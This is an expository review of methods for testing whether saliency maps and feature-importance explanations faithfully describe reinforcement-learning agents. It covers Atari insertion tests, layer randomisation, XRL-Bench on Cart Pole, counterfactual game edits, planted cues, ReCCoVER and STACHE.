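Huber and colleagues ran what they believe was the first computational comparison of how faithful different saliency maps are for reinforcement-learning agents. They trained agents on Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout with DQN, an algorithm that learns Q-values, and compared five perturbation methods: Greydanus's blurring, SARFA, LIME, Occlusion and RISE. Occlusion covers small squares with a single colour and measures the drop in the chosen action's Q-value. RISE covers random parts of the screen many times and scores a pixel highly if the Q-value tends to be high when that pixel is visible.

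The agents see frames of 84 by 84 pixels. For 1,000 states from each game, Huber and colleagues restored the pixels 84 at a time, about 1.2% of the frame per step. They left out the deletion test because they thought it was too similar to how these methods compute their scores.

They used the chosen action's Q-value, divided by its value in the original state, to represent the agent's estimate of the state value. They used the action's advantage over the average Q-value to represent the agent's preference among actions. They replaced hidden pixels with either black or random noise. The table gives the average areas for Pac-Man, where higher is better.

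| Method | State value, black | State value, noise | Action preference, black | Action preference, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion with black squares | 3.08 | 0.54 | 1.23 | −0.52 |
| Occlusion with grey squares | 0.32 | 2.98 | −0.13 | 0.44 |
| SARFA with black circles | 0.83 | 0.76 | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| SARFA with blurring | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 1.12 |
| Greydanus's blurring | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.15 | −0.03 |
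| RISE | 1.01 | 1.10 | 0.21 | −0.01 |
| Random maps | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.06 | −0.22 |

When both the methods and the test hide pixels with black, occlusion is much better than SARFA at finding the pixels that matter for the state value, while SARFA is better at finding those that matter for the choice of action. The same pattern appears in Frostbite. This fits the earlier example of the fuel light, which changes all the Q-values without affecting the steering. The on-screen score in Pac-Man is a real equivalent, because a high score is a good sign for the agent, but the agent doesn't need to know the score to decide where to go. The other methods frequently highlighted the score, but none of the SARFA maps that Huber and colleagues looked at did.

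The occlusion colour matters even more than the method. Changing the occluding squares from black to grey cuts the result for state value from 3.08 to 0.32 when the test uses black as the replacement, and raises it from 0.54 to 2.98 when the test uses noise. SARFA's results for action preference change in a similar way. On Frostbite and Space Invaders, with noise as the replacement and action preference as the output, random maps narrowly beat every method in the main comparison, though some variants with a different replacement do better than random.

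Results also varied a lot from state to state. For example, occlusion's average of 3.08 has a standard deviation of 3.2, so the average is a poor predictor of how good the map of any one state is.

Huber and colleagues tuned the methods' settings on the insertion test itself, trying 4,918 combinations and keeping the best that took at most about three seconds per map. This is better than adjusting the settings until the maps look reasonable, which they say is common. But it means the comparison partly measures how well each method can be fitted to the test.

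They conclude that no method can identify in general which part of the screen mattered most. SARFA with black circles can identify the objects that mattered for Pac-Man's choice of action, because the game's background is black and painting an object black removes it. Occlusion with black squares can identify those that mattered for the agent's estimate of its prospects. This is a reasonable defence of the methods, but it requires people to know which of these they want to find out and to replace the hidden part of the screen with something that makes sense in their game.

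### Randomising the network's layers

A different kind of test changes the network instead of the input. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced it with the function f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its gradient is (w₁, w₂), so replacing the learned weights with random ones changes the explanation, as it should. In a deep network, the test randomises the output layer's weights first, then those of each earlier layer in turn, and computes a new map at every stage. A variant randomises one layer at a time and leaves the others unchanged. If the map hardly changes, it can't depend much on what the network has learned.

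Some popular methods fail the randomisation test. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points to guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method, whose maps look similar throughout the randomisation. Such a map may outline the objects in a picture well, but it would do so for almost any network. The textbook also describes a related check, which is to train a network on random labels. The maps for that network shouldn't highlight whatever distinguishes the real classes, since the network couldn't have learned it.

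Huber and colleagues applied the layer test to their four agents. They compared the maps using three similarity measures, and compared each new map with a sign-reversed copy so that a map wouldn't count as different just because its signs had flipped. Most of the methods passed, but Greydanus's blurring depended only weakly on the output layer. This is a serious problem because the output layer turns the network's internal description of the screen into a value for each action.

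To find the cause, Huber and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time. Replacing the blur with black circles made hardly any difference. Scoring the change in the chosen action's Q-value, instead of the sum of squared changes in all the Q-values, made the maps depend strongly on the output layer. They suggest that the original formula picks up a general disturbance in the outputs. There may also be a geometric reason, because random output weights tend to preserve the rough size of a change in the layer below, but not which actions it favours. A sum over all the actions can therefore look similar with trained and random weights, while the effect on one particular action will not.

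LIME's result shows that the test can also wrongly suggest that an explanation does not depend on the network. LIME's maps from before and after randomisation scored as very similar on the measure that compares edges, but not on the other two measures. LIME gives every pixel in a patch the same score, and the patches depend only on the image, so the edges between patches stay in the same places even when the network changes.

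Passing the test alone is weak evidence that a method works, because a method that drew a new random map for every network would pass easily. Huber and colleagues therefore use the test to identify methods that don't work, rather than to rank the ones that pass.

### Seven methods on Cart Pole

Xiong and colleagues used XRL-Bench to compare seven methods on policies whose state is a list of numbers, and added tests with small noise. Four of their measures concern faithfulness:

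- AIM (accuracy with important features masked) sets the top-ranked features to zero and counts how often the policy still picks the same action. Lower is better.
- AUM does the same with the bottom-ranked features, so higher is better.
- PGI (prediction gap on important features) adds a little random noise to the top-ranked features and measures the average change in the policy's output, |f(x) − f(x′)|. Higher is better.
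- PGU does the same with the bottom-ranked features, so lower is better.

Each result summarises the curve over all possible numbers of altered features. A fifth measure, relative input stability (RIS), shows how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. It divides the relative change in the scores by the relative change in the input and takes the largest value found near the original state, where a lower value is better.

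Cart Pole has the smallest state of the four tasks, with four features. Of the methods in the table, DeepSHAP estimates Shapley values by passing contributions back through the network's layers, and GradientSHAP combines ideas from SHAP and integrated gradients.

| Method | AIM (lower is better) | AUM (higher) | PGI (higher) | PGU (lower) | RIS (lower) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularSHAP | 0.134 | 0.960 | 0.452 | 0.522 | 30.7 |
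| Integrated gradients | 0.260 | 0.837 | 0.654 | 0.311 | 13.7 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.268 | 0.827 | 0.655 | 0.312 | 18.5 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.377 | 0.740 | 0.651 | 0.324 | 21.1 |
| LIME | 0.613 | 0.564 | 0.646 | 0.329 | 34.1 |
| Greydanus's blurring | 0.556 | 0.574 | 0.411 | 0.569 | 54.7 |
| SARFA | 0.602 | 0.558 | 0.503 | 0.569 | 54.2 |

TabularSHAP, which explains a tree-based copy of the policy, is clearly the best when the test masks features. Masking the features it ranks highest usually changes the action, and masking those it ranks lowest almost never does. But its ranking is in the wrong order by the noise test, where noise on its top features changes the output less (0.452) than noise on its bottom ones (0.522). LIME gets the expected order with noise, but masking its top features leaves the action unchanged more often than masking its bottom ones does. Integrated gradients gets the expected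 order on both tests.

Xiong and colleagues blame the noise tests for TabularSHAP's poor result, saying that the effects of noise vary with its direction and size and that the tests lack a solid theoretical basis. This objection has some merit, but the same noise gave sensible results for four of the other methods. It also seems inconsistent to discount the noise tests here while using them as evidence that gradient methods work well.

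The results are also hard to compare because some methods got two attempts and others got one. A score can be negative, so "most important" could mean the highest score or the largest absolute score. Xiong and colleagues tried both rules and kept the better result for each method. SARFA and the blurring method produce only positive scores, so both rules give them the same ranking. If Xiong and colleagues chose the rule separately for each measure, a method's AIM and PGI may be based on two different rankings.

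On the other tasks, TabularSHAP continued to do well with masking and had the best result in seven of the eight AIM and AUM comparisons. The exception was on Flappy Bird, where the agent does nothing about ten times as often as it flaps. In that game, for each of the other six methods, masking the top-ranked features changed the agent's action less often than masking the bottom-ranked ones.

As with retrained copies, stability doesn't show that the scores are right. A method that gave the same four numbers in every state would have a perfect RIS of zero. If a policy depends on different features on each side of a boundary, a faithful explanation should change when the state crosses it. RIS also uses relative changes, so a score that moves from 0.001 to 0.002 counts as doubled, even if both values are negligible.

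### Why the measures disagree

A simple policy can produce the disagreement on Cart Pole without any fault in the tests. Suppose the agent's Q-values are

Q(right) = 50 − 20|x| + (3θ + θ̇) and Q(left) = 50 − 20|x| − (3θ + θ̇)

where x is the cart's position, θ is the pole's angle and θ̇ is how fast the angle changes. The first part says that the agent expects less reward the further it is from the centre. Only the second part affects the choice between right and left. Let x = 1, θ = 0.05 and θ̇ = −0.1, so the agent pushes right.

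| Change | New action | Change in the Q-value of pushing right |
|---|---|---|
| Set position to 0 | Right | 20 |
| Set angle to 0 | Left | −0.15 |
| Add 0.1 to position | Right | −2 |
| Add 0.1 to angle | Right | 0.3 |

An explanation that ranks the angle first will score well on AIM, and one that ranks the position first will score well on PGI if the output is a Q-value. The output probably is a Q-value in XRL-Bench, since the Cart Pole network was trained with DQN. TabularSHAP's copy is trained only on states and actions, so it cannot learn that position lowers both Q-values, whereas the gradient methods work on the network itself. This may explain much of the difference, but confirming it would require repeating the noise test with the gap between the two Q-values as the output.

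The size of the change to a feature can also matter. When a policy is almost certain of its action, tests that add only a little noise have the same weakness as gradients, while setting a feature to zero may still reverse the decision.

Shanklin and colleagues generalise this by sorting eight established measures into three groups. The first group tests whether the scores predict the size of changes in the output. The second, which includes deletion and PGI, tests whether disturbing the top features changes the output. The third, which includes insertion and PGU, tests whether the top features alone are enough to keep the output unchanged.

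A model with four features and an output of 20 illustrates the conflict. Hiding a single feature lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. Three explanations give the features different scores, and each explanation does best on one measure.

| Scores of the four features | Average squared error in predicting the single drops (lower is better) | Output lost when only the top two are visible (lower) | Output lost when the top two are hidden (higher) |
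|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The first explanation exactly predicts the drop from hiding each feature alone. But hiding the third and fourth features together causes a 19-point drop, far more than the drops of 2 and 1 points from hiding them separately, because each can largely make up for the other. Only the last explanation ranks those two features at the top.

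Shanklin and colleagues argue that none of these measures is correct in general. A list of scores doesn't come with an explanation of what the scores mean, so people have to decide that based on how they will use them. In their credit-scoring example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything without the other. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 points each to the short history and the heavy credit use, so a notice with room for two reasons would list the missed payments and the enquiries. But an applicant looking for an error in their records would want to know that correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either reason on the notice.

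The same approach works for agents. A developer worried about a sensor failing can replace its reading with whatever a broken sensor reports and check whether the action changes, or add realistic noise if the worry is imprecision. Matching the test to the concern is more useful than averaging AIM and PGI into a single faithfulness score, but disagreements between tests can still count against an explanation. If a developer says that a feature drives the action, but hiding it never changes the action, the claim fails even if the explanation does well on a Q-value test.

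### Inputs the policy has never met

Like marginal Shapley values, tests that hide features can depend on states that never occur. Huber and colleagues found that their agents sometimes gave a completely hidden screen a higher value than the original screen. Restoring the pixels then lowers the value, so a map that ranks the important pixels first can get a worse score. Rescaling every curve to run from 0 to 1 made this worse by turning these curves upside down.

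Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, found that completely random explanations sometimes scored higher than correct ones on a standard removal test. An older remedy, ROAR, removes the supposedly important features from the training data, trains a new model and checks how much worse it performs. The new model has therefore seen such inputs before, but the pattern of the removed parts can reveal the answer. For example, if the removed pixels form the exact shape of a dog, the new model can learn to identify the dog from that shape.

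Retraining also means that ROAR measures whether the remaining features contain enough information to do the task, not which features the original policy uses. The car in the earlier example averages a radar reading and a camera reading that always agree. If we remove the radar and retrain, the new policy will use the camera and drive just as well. ROAR would therefore rate the radar as unimportant, even though the original policy depends on it.

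Zheng and colleagues propose a milder fix, which is to continue training the model briefly on inputs with random parts missing, up to some maximum share of the input. They then test explanations by removing random subsets of the top-ranked features, up to the same maximum. Because the parts missing in training don't come from any explanation, they can't leak its contents, and one retrained model can be used to test every method.

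To check the repair, they degraded a good explanation method in steps by adding random changes, so they knew in advance how the versions should rank. Their test recovered this ranking better than earlier tests did on images, time series and text, but they did not try it on agents. The known ranking also assumes that the original method was faithful. And the test runs on the retrained model, which, like a surrogate, might depend on somewhat different features from the original model.

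It would be better to train the policy with missing inputs from the start. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes this part of its definition of faithfulness, which requires that scores predict the effects of a stated set of changes to within a stated tolerance, and that the model's training covered changes of that kind. The second condition seems too strict if it means every test needs special training, because moving the vehicle ahead from 15 metres to 40 gives the driving policy an ordinary state. But the condition is a good reason to distrust a result that depends on black rectangles or impossible combinations of readings.

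Researchers can sometimes remove an input without replacing it. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) compared saliency maps for a transformer, a type of network that combines information from different image patches through a step called attention. The network classifies breast scans, and blocking a patch in the attention step removes it from the calculation. When the researchers painted patches black instead, all the methods had deletion scores (lower is better) between 0.346 and 0.358, hardly different from the 0.355 for a random order. When they blocked the patches, the random order scored 0.512 and the best two methods scored 0.336.

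The larger gap suggests that painting the patches black damaged the network's predictions so much that the order no longer mattered. It doesn't prove that the ranking under the new test is right, since nobody knows which parts of the scans the network used. The repair also can't be used on the small fully connected networks that play Cart Pole and LunarLander, because every input must have some value. For those networks, the best option is probably to fill in values from other states and report how much the choice of values affects the results.

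### Scores designed to pass

If a test defines what counts as a good explanation, people can optimise their explanations for it. Some methods pass certain tests by construction. Sarpong and Commey note that one common measure checks whether the scores add up to the change in the model's output, and that integrated gradients guarantees this for any baseline, including a useless one.

Perturbation methods have a similar advantage when they use the same replacement as the test. Occlusion with black squares did well when the test used black and poorly when it used noise. Xiong and colleagues similarly attribute LIME's good PGI and PGU results to the fact that the method and the test both use the output for the same action.

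Others deliberately optimise for the tests. *Metric-Guided Synthesis of Class Activation Mapping* (2025) searches for formulas whose saliency maps score well on chosen measures, including versions of insertion and deletion. Møller and colleagues train a second network to rank pixels for a large area under the insertion curve. During training, this network ranks the pixels, keeps a random number of the top-ranked ones, hides the rest, and learns from how confident the classifier remains.

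Averaged over four image classifiers, their method scored 0.494 on the insertion area minus the deletion area, compared with 0.422 for RISE and 0.374 for integrated gradients. It came first on three classifiers and fifth on the other. It also did well on measures it hadn't directly optimised. For one classifier, hiding the top 17% of pixels was enough on average to change the predicted class, compared with 24% for RISE and 31% for integrated gradients. Its maps changed little when the researchers added noise to the image, but almost completely when they randomised the classifier's weights.

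Møller and colleagues argue that the curves are a sensible target. With the best possible insertion curve, the pixels restored at each step are the set of that size that preserves the most of the model's output, provided that each best set contains the smaller ones. They acknowledge that this condition is unrealistic for many models. To address the worry about replacements, they test zeros, blurring and noise, and find that their method performs best with all three.

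But these are the same three replacements that they used in training, so the result doesn't show how the method would do with a fourth. The test that hides pixels until the predicted class changes also used zeros. Optimising for a test is legitimate, and the resulting map may be the best available answer to which pixels are enough to keep the output high. But a good result on the curves is then no longer independent evidence of anything else. For an agent, it would be useful to test whether such a map predicts what the policy does when an object moves.

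### Checking the tests themselves

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019) borrows methods that psychologists use to check questionnaires. It tests whether a measure ranks explanation methods consistently from one image to another and whether measures meant to capture the same quality agree. The existing measures were unreliable for the model it examined. It recommends using several measures and finding out why they vary before relying on any of them. Huber and colleagues followed this advice by using two replacements and two outputs, and would otherwise have missed most of what they found.

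Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, argue that one can verify an explanation of a system only if one already knows how the system works. They propose the Atari 2600 games console as a test case, and rebuilt it as a program that gradient methods can work on. The program's memory and screen exactly match those of an established emulator on all 64 supported games. Researchers could use it to check whether a gradient method correctly traces a pixel back to the joystick or to a particular byte of the game's code.

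So far, they have shown this only for the path from the joystick to the screen, and the gradients are substitutes, because the console's logic runs in yes-or-no steps that have no real gradient. More importantly, only the console's mechanism is known. The neural network that plays on it is still opaque, so the approach can test explanation methods but not any particular explanation of a policy.

Simple policies, such as decision trees, seem useful for testing explanation methods. Maier and colleagues dismiss them because a tree is its own explanation, which leaves a method nothing to get wrong, but methods have failed on simple policies. In a soft tree that tested only tilt, adding up the weights along the path gave tilt a score of zero, and the features that appeared to matter differed between copies of a hand-written lander policy. A method that fails on policies this simple is unlikely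 to do better on a neural network, and such checks take very little effort.

Kim and colleagues' Crafter test edits the state instead of hiding features. Their system uses SHAP scores as useful hints that may be wrong, and it checks claims only by running the policy itself on an edited state.

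## Do the explanations hold when the situation itself is changed?

Covering part of a game's screen usually produces an image that the game would never draw. Moving the ball and letting the game redraw the screen gives the policy an ordinary image. This test is also closer to what people want to know, because someone who concludes from a saliency map that an agent aims at a gap in a wall is predicting what the agent will do when the gap is somewhere else.

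### Changing the pixels and changing the game

An Atari game keeps a record of where everything is, draws an image from that record, and sends the image to the policy. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, point out that saliency methods step in only after the drawing. They blur or cover pixels while the ball, the paddle and the bricks stay where they are. Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of intervention:

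- A distortion changes the pixels but neither the state of the game nor the meaning of the scene. Most saliency methods do this.
- A semantics-preserving intervention changes the state of the game but keeps the concept that the claim is about. If we mirror the screen in Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, a gap on the left becomes a gap on the right, but it is still a gap.
- A fat-hand intervention changes the state in a way that also alters the concept. Teleporting the player to a new position, for example, may also change which enemies are nearby.

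The last two depend on the claim, since an edit can preserve one concept and alter another. Atrey and colleagues made such edits with Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets researchers set any part of the game's state.

They also surveyed how researchers had been using saliency maps. They started with 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents in 11 of them. All 46 treated the highlighted areas as what the agent was focusing on. Forty also proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. One of those three experiments just collected more maps from other runs, so researchers tested only two claims by changing the input and watching how the agent responded.

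Some of the claims would be hard to test, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver, which it "misunderstood as an enemy". Atrey and colleagues recommend stating which objects are highlighted, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and what behaviour should result. The survey counts untested claims, so it doesn't show how many are false, and it covers only Atari papers from 2019 or earlier.

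### Three case studies

Atrey and colleagues then tested three claims of their own on agents trained with A2C, using gradient maps, Greydanus's blurring, and a method that covers whole objects.

The first claim was that a Breakout agent had learned to aim at tunnels. Strong players dig a tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it and scores quickly. Greydanus and colleagues saw their agent's value map suddenly start highlighting the far left of the wall, which lasted for about 70 frames, and interpreted this as a "tunneling mode".

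Atrey and colleagues found a similar highlight on a tunnel. It got weaker when they shifted the bricks left and stronger when they shifted them right. It also did not move with the tunnel when they mirrored the bricks, ball and paddle together. They concluded that the highlight depended heavily on where the tunnel was on the screen, and that neither the tunnel itself nor its position relative to the ball and paddle explained it.

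The second claim concerned Amidar, a maze game. The maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player, which suggested that the agent might use the score to track its place along a familiar route. The researchers changed the displayed score in four ways: resetting it to zero every 5 to 20 steps, replacing it with a random number just as often, fixing it for the whole game, or starting it at 3,000 and counting down. They ran 50 samples and looked at the first 1,000 steps.

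The changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, typically because the agent died early, but the saliency of the score stayed much the same. Correlations between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, and only one was statistically significant.

Atrey and colleagues take this as evidence that the maps reveal little about behaviour, but it also partly supports the maps. They highlighted the score as important to the agent, and changing the score did affect how it played. But they couldn't show what the agent used the score for, or which changes would do the most harm. The highlight also needn't weaken when the score is wrong, since an agent can depend on a wrong number as much as on a right one.

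The third claim was that enemies in Amidar become more salient as they approach the player. Over 1,000 frames, Atrey and colleagues found little relationship between distance and saliency for most of the five enemies. For one enemy the correlation was −0.275, so it tended to be more salient when close. (The paper gives −0.298 for another, but the p-value of 0.35 fits −0.030, so this is probably a misprint.) When the researchers changed the enemies' positions, all five correlations were between −0.063 and 0.039, and none was significant. The pattern they had noticed by eye was therefore not an effect of distance. The experiment measured changes in the saliency maps, not in the agent's movement, so it doesn't show that the agent ignores nearby enemies.

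### Must a faithful map stay the same?

In the tunnel experiment, Atrey and colleagues assume that if the agent has learned about tunnels, its map should look similar wherever the tunnel is. They justify this by saying that learned policies "should be semantically invariant" when someone manipulates the game. It isn't safe to assume that a particular policy has this property, though it may be reasonable to want it.

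Suppose a Breakout policy moves the paddle left with probability 0.8 when there is a gap in the left half of the wall and 0.5 otherwise. Filling in a single gap on the left lowers this probability by 0.3, while filling in a gap on the right doesn't change it. A faithful map should therefore highlight the gap when it is on the left, and stop highlighting it when we mirror the wall and the gap moves to the right.

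Many trained policies seem to lack this kind of invariance. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) changed 15 Atari games in ways that should make them easier or leave the difficulty about the same. In Freeway, for example, where a chicken has to cross a road, they stopped all the cars. Human players improved on 13 of the games. Agents trained with IMPALA, which coped best among the standard deep-learning methods, lost more than half their performance on 10. A policy may therefore treat two situations differently even when people see them as equivalent. The researchers picked these games partly because most agents did badly on the changed versions, so the figures don't show how common such failures are.

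The tunnel experiment is therefore good evidence against the claim that the agent aims at tunnels in general, but weak evidence that the map was unfaithful. Testing the map would require filling in the tunnel in each position and measuring how the agent's actions change. If the tunnel affected the agent equally in both positions but the map highlighted it in only one, the map would be unfaithful.

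In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found that importance maps for agents trained on Pong highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looks sensible. But when the researchers made the opponent's paddle invisible while it continued to play, the agents did no better than random ones. The opponent is programmed to follow the ball, and the correlation between their vertical positions is above 0.99. The agents had apparently learned to use the opponent's paddle to judge where the ball was.

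Delfosse and colleagues say that this result calls the faithfulness of such maps into question. I think it instead challenges the usual interpretation of the maps, because they did highlight the opponent's paddle and the agents did depend on it. People couldn't tell from the maps that the agents used the paddle as a substitute for the ball.

In one comparison, saliency maps predicted how agents would respond when objects were recoloured. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* measured the share of total saliency on each object in Breakout for agents trained with four algorithms. The bricks received about 60% for agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN, and about 20% for agents trained with A2C and PPO. Recolouring the bricks made the DQN and QR-DQN agents fail almost completely at times during training, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as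 before. Recolouring the score display and the wall above the bricks, which none of the agents attended to much, had no measurable effect on any of them.

This design is stronger than looking at a single map, because all the agents saw the same bricks and the researchers measured the effect on their play. But it compares only four algorithms, and an average over many frames can't show whether the map for any one decision is right.

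### Agents with a planted cue

Another way to test an explanation is to train an agent to rely on something known in advance. Greydanus and colleagues added a row of "hint pixels" to the top of the screen in three Atari games. For one group of agents, the pixels encoded the action a strong expert would most probably take, and for a control group they were random. Both groups learned to copy the expert, so the first group could get the expert's likely action from the pixels, while the control group had to look at the game. After 3 million frames, all the agents scored at or above human level, and the researchers couldn't tell the groups apart by watching them play.

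The saliency maps distinguished the two groups in all three games. The control group makes this more convincing, because a method that highlighted any unusual row of pixels would have highlighted the random ones too. But the test is easy, because the cue never moves, is unrelated to the rest of the picture and gives the answer every time. Greydanus and colleagues also don't report scrambling the hints to measure how much the first group depended on them.

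They then showed 31 students videos of one agent from each group playing Breakout, first without saliency maps and then with them, and asked which agent had the more robust strategy.

| | Agent with useful hints | Control agent | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video alone | 48.4% | 35.5% | 16.1% |
| Video with saliency map | 25.8% | 58.1% | 16.1% |

Without the maps, 67.7% of the students thought the agent with useful hints relied mainly on the ball, and the same share correctly chose the hint pixels once they had the maps. The maps evidently helped, though about a quarter of the students still picked the wrong agent as more robust. Every student saw the videos without maps first, so watching the agents a second time could explain some of the improvement.

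### ReCCoVER's search for misleading features

A planted cue can also test methods that look for harmful dependence directly. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *ReCCoVER*, search for states where a policy relies on a correlation that could break. Their method has four steps:

1. Find critical states, where the policy's estimated value is higher than in any state it could reach with one action. These are often moments just before a large reward.
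2. Train a second network that learns a separate policy for each of several sets of features, by masking the features outside the set.
3. In each critical state, force one feature to a different value, and keep the changes that lead to states the original policy rarely visits.
4. Run the original policy and the alternatives from each changed state. If the original does much worse than an alternative that ignores some feature, flag the state.

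The comparison in the last step is needed because the change may have made the task impossible, in which case the alternatives should fail along with the policy.

Gajcin and Dusparic tested this on a taxi that picks up and drops off passengers on a 5-by-5 grid. They added a passenger description that normally goes with a particular destination, and randomised the real destination during training so the policy had to rely on the description. ReCCoVER found 16 critical states and tried an average of 8.8 changes in each. It flagged four states, one for each possible destination, all just before a drop-off. It flagged none of the pick-ups, where the destination doesn't matter yet.

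In the other task, a car learned to follow the vehicle ahead instead of obeying a traffic light. ReCCoVER found two critical states and flagged one, in which the light is red but the vehicle ahead drives on. The car follows it through the red light, while an alternative policy, which ignores the other vehicle's action, stops.

Gajcin and Dusparic then trained new policies to use the recommended features in the problem states, and ReCCoVER flagged neither policy. For the traffic task, though, this check covered only one critical state.

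The examples show that a feature can be misleading in one state and necessary in another. The car should ignore the vehicle ahead when deciding whether to run a red light, but not when the light is green and the vehicle is in the way. An importance score averaged over the episode would hide this difference.

The results are less informative about how well ReCCoVER would work on an unfamiliar policy. The researchers gave it only four sets of features for the taxi task and three for the traffic task, including sets without the misleading feature. Someone who didn't know what to look for would have to try many more. The researchers also identified by hand which regions of the state space the flagged states belonged to. And because the method examines only critical states, it could miss a flaw in the policy that causes harm in other states.

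### Checking an explanation's claims in Crafter

People often see importance scores as part of a longer explanation, which can add further mistakes. Kim and colleagues' Crafter benchmark tests such explanations by measuring how well they predict a policy's actions in edited states. Its 41 scenarios cover three policies and four types of question: why the policy chose an action, what it would do if something were different, what would make it choose another action, and what it plans to do next.

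The policies receive 104 named features, including the player's surroundings, inventory and health. Four tools were available to explain them: SHAP, a search for edits that change the action, HIGHLIGHTS' summary of important moments, and a tool that edits the state and runs the policy. A dashboard that displayed the output of the first three scored 0.20. In the best system, a language model drafted an explanation using all four tools, then listed the draft's claims and tested the doubtful ones. For instance, to test a claim that the policy made a stone pickaxe to get iron, the system could remove the iron-related features and check whether the policy still made the pickaxe. It dropped or rewrote claims that failed.

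| Explanation | Why | What if | What would change the action | Plan | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dashboard of tools | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Language model with tools, claims unchecked | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Language model with tools, claims checked | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

These scores rate whole explanations, not SHAP alone. The dashboard's 0.20 isn't SHAP's accuracy, because the dashboard also included other tools and the evaluator had to turn a page of raw numbers into predictions. Kim and colleagues attribute part of the dashboard's low score to how little useful information it conveyed. Still, on the "why" questions, the unchecked language model did worse than the raw output it was supposed to make easier to understand.

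The improvement seems to come from the checking rather than from a second round of writing. When Kim and colleagues compared different revisions of the same drafts, checking beat general reflection by 0.22 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.28) and did better in 34 of the 41 scenarios. However, each question took about 38,700 tokens (pieces of text that the model reads or writes) with checking, compared with 14,900 without it.

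The checked explanations may also have an advantage in the test, because the system checks claims by editing the state and the benchmark scores explanations the same way. An explanation that reports the result of one edit makes it easy to predict the result of a similar one. In a separate experiment on tabular data, Kim and colleagues gave less credit for predictions that merely repeated an edit mentioned in the explanation, but they don't describe doing this for Crafter. They acknowledge that testing every explanation on the same fixed set of edits would be a useful addition.

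Questions that test an explanation of a policy also have to be about that policy. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (Gross and Spieker, 2026) grades language models against exact answers, but its questions are about which actions are best in an environment, not which features a policy uses.

### STACHE's exact search

If the states are discrete and there aren't too many of them, one can skip the importance scores and search for the smallest edit that changes the action. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) does this by running the policy on neighbouring states. It defines the distance between two states as the total change in the numerical features plus the number of other features that differ. The search moves outwards from the original state one step at a time, recording each state where the action changes and continuing only from states where it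 stays the same.

This gives the robustness region, which is the connected set of states around the original where the policy takes the same action. It also gives the minimal counterfactuals, which are the closest states where the policy takes a different action.

Elashkin and Grumberg applied STACHE to a taxi task like the one above, but without the passenger description. In one state, the taxi is on the same square as the passenger, and a fully trained policy picks the passenger up. The robustness region contains only three states, which differ in the passenger's destination. Moving the taxi by one square or the passenger to another stop changes the action. In another state, the taxi is driving south towards a passenger, and the region contains 125 states, because the policy goes south for many combinations of passenger location and destination. A half-trained policy wrongly drives north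 there, and any one-step change to the state changes its action.

The size of the region is hard to interpret without knowing what the policy should do. Elashkin and Grumberg treat the three-state region for picking up a passenger as a sign of precision, but in a different grid task they treat a two-state region for moving forward as a sign that the policy is brittle. Both readings are plausible, but they depend on knowledge of the tasks.

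Unlike importance scores, STACHE's answers need no baseline, replacement values or surrogate, and they give both the edit and the resulting action. They can also reveal redundancy. Suppose the vehicle that looks for a right arrow or "10 miles" would turn left if it saw neither. Changing only one of them would not alter its action, so the search would continue and find the left turn after changing both.

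The answers are exact only for the chosen features and distances. In the taxi task, moving the taxi one square counts as one step, and so does moving the passenger from one corner of the grid to another. The search can also pass through states that never occur. The pick-up region contains three of the taxi's four possible destinations, so the fourth must change the action. The fourth is presumably the stop where the passenger is already waiting, which a passenger never requests as a destination.

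A minimal counterfactual also leaves out features that need a larger change to alter the action. If a small tilt or a large drop in speed would each stop a lander from firing its engine, the search for the smallest edit returns only the tilt. The counterfactual doesn't show how close the policy was to choosing another action either, because it is based only on which action was chosen. Importance scores can give a rough estimate, for all the features at once, of how strongly each affects the action's probability.

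The main obstacle is the number of states. Dividing each of the lander's six continuous features into 20 values and keeping the two yes-or-no leg features would give 256 million states. STACHE's faster version stops once it has found all the closest states with a different action, but it can still take a long time when those states are far away. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) notes that researchers have so far applied counterfactual explanations of agents only in simplified environments such as grid worlds and Atari games. For a policy with many continuous inputs, it is more practical to use importance scores to choose which features to edit, and then run the policy on a few edited states.
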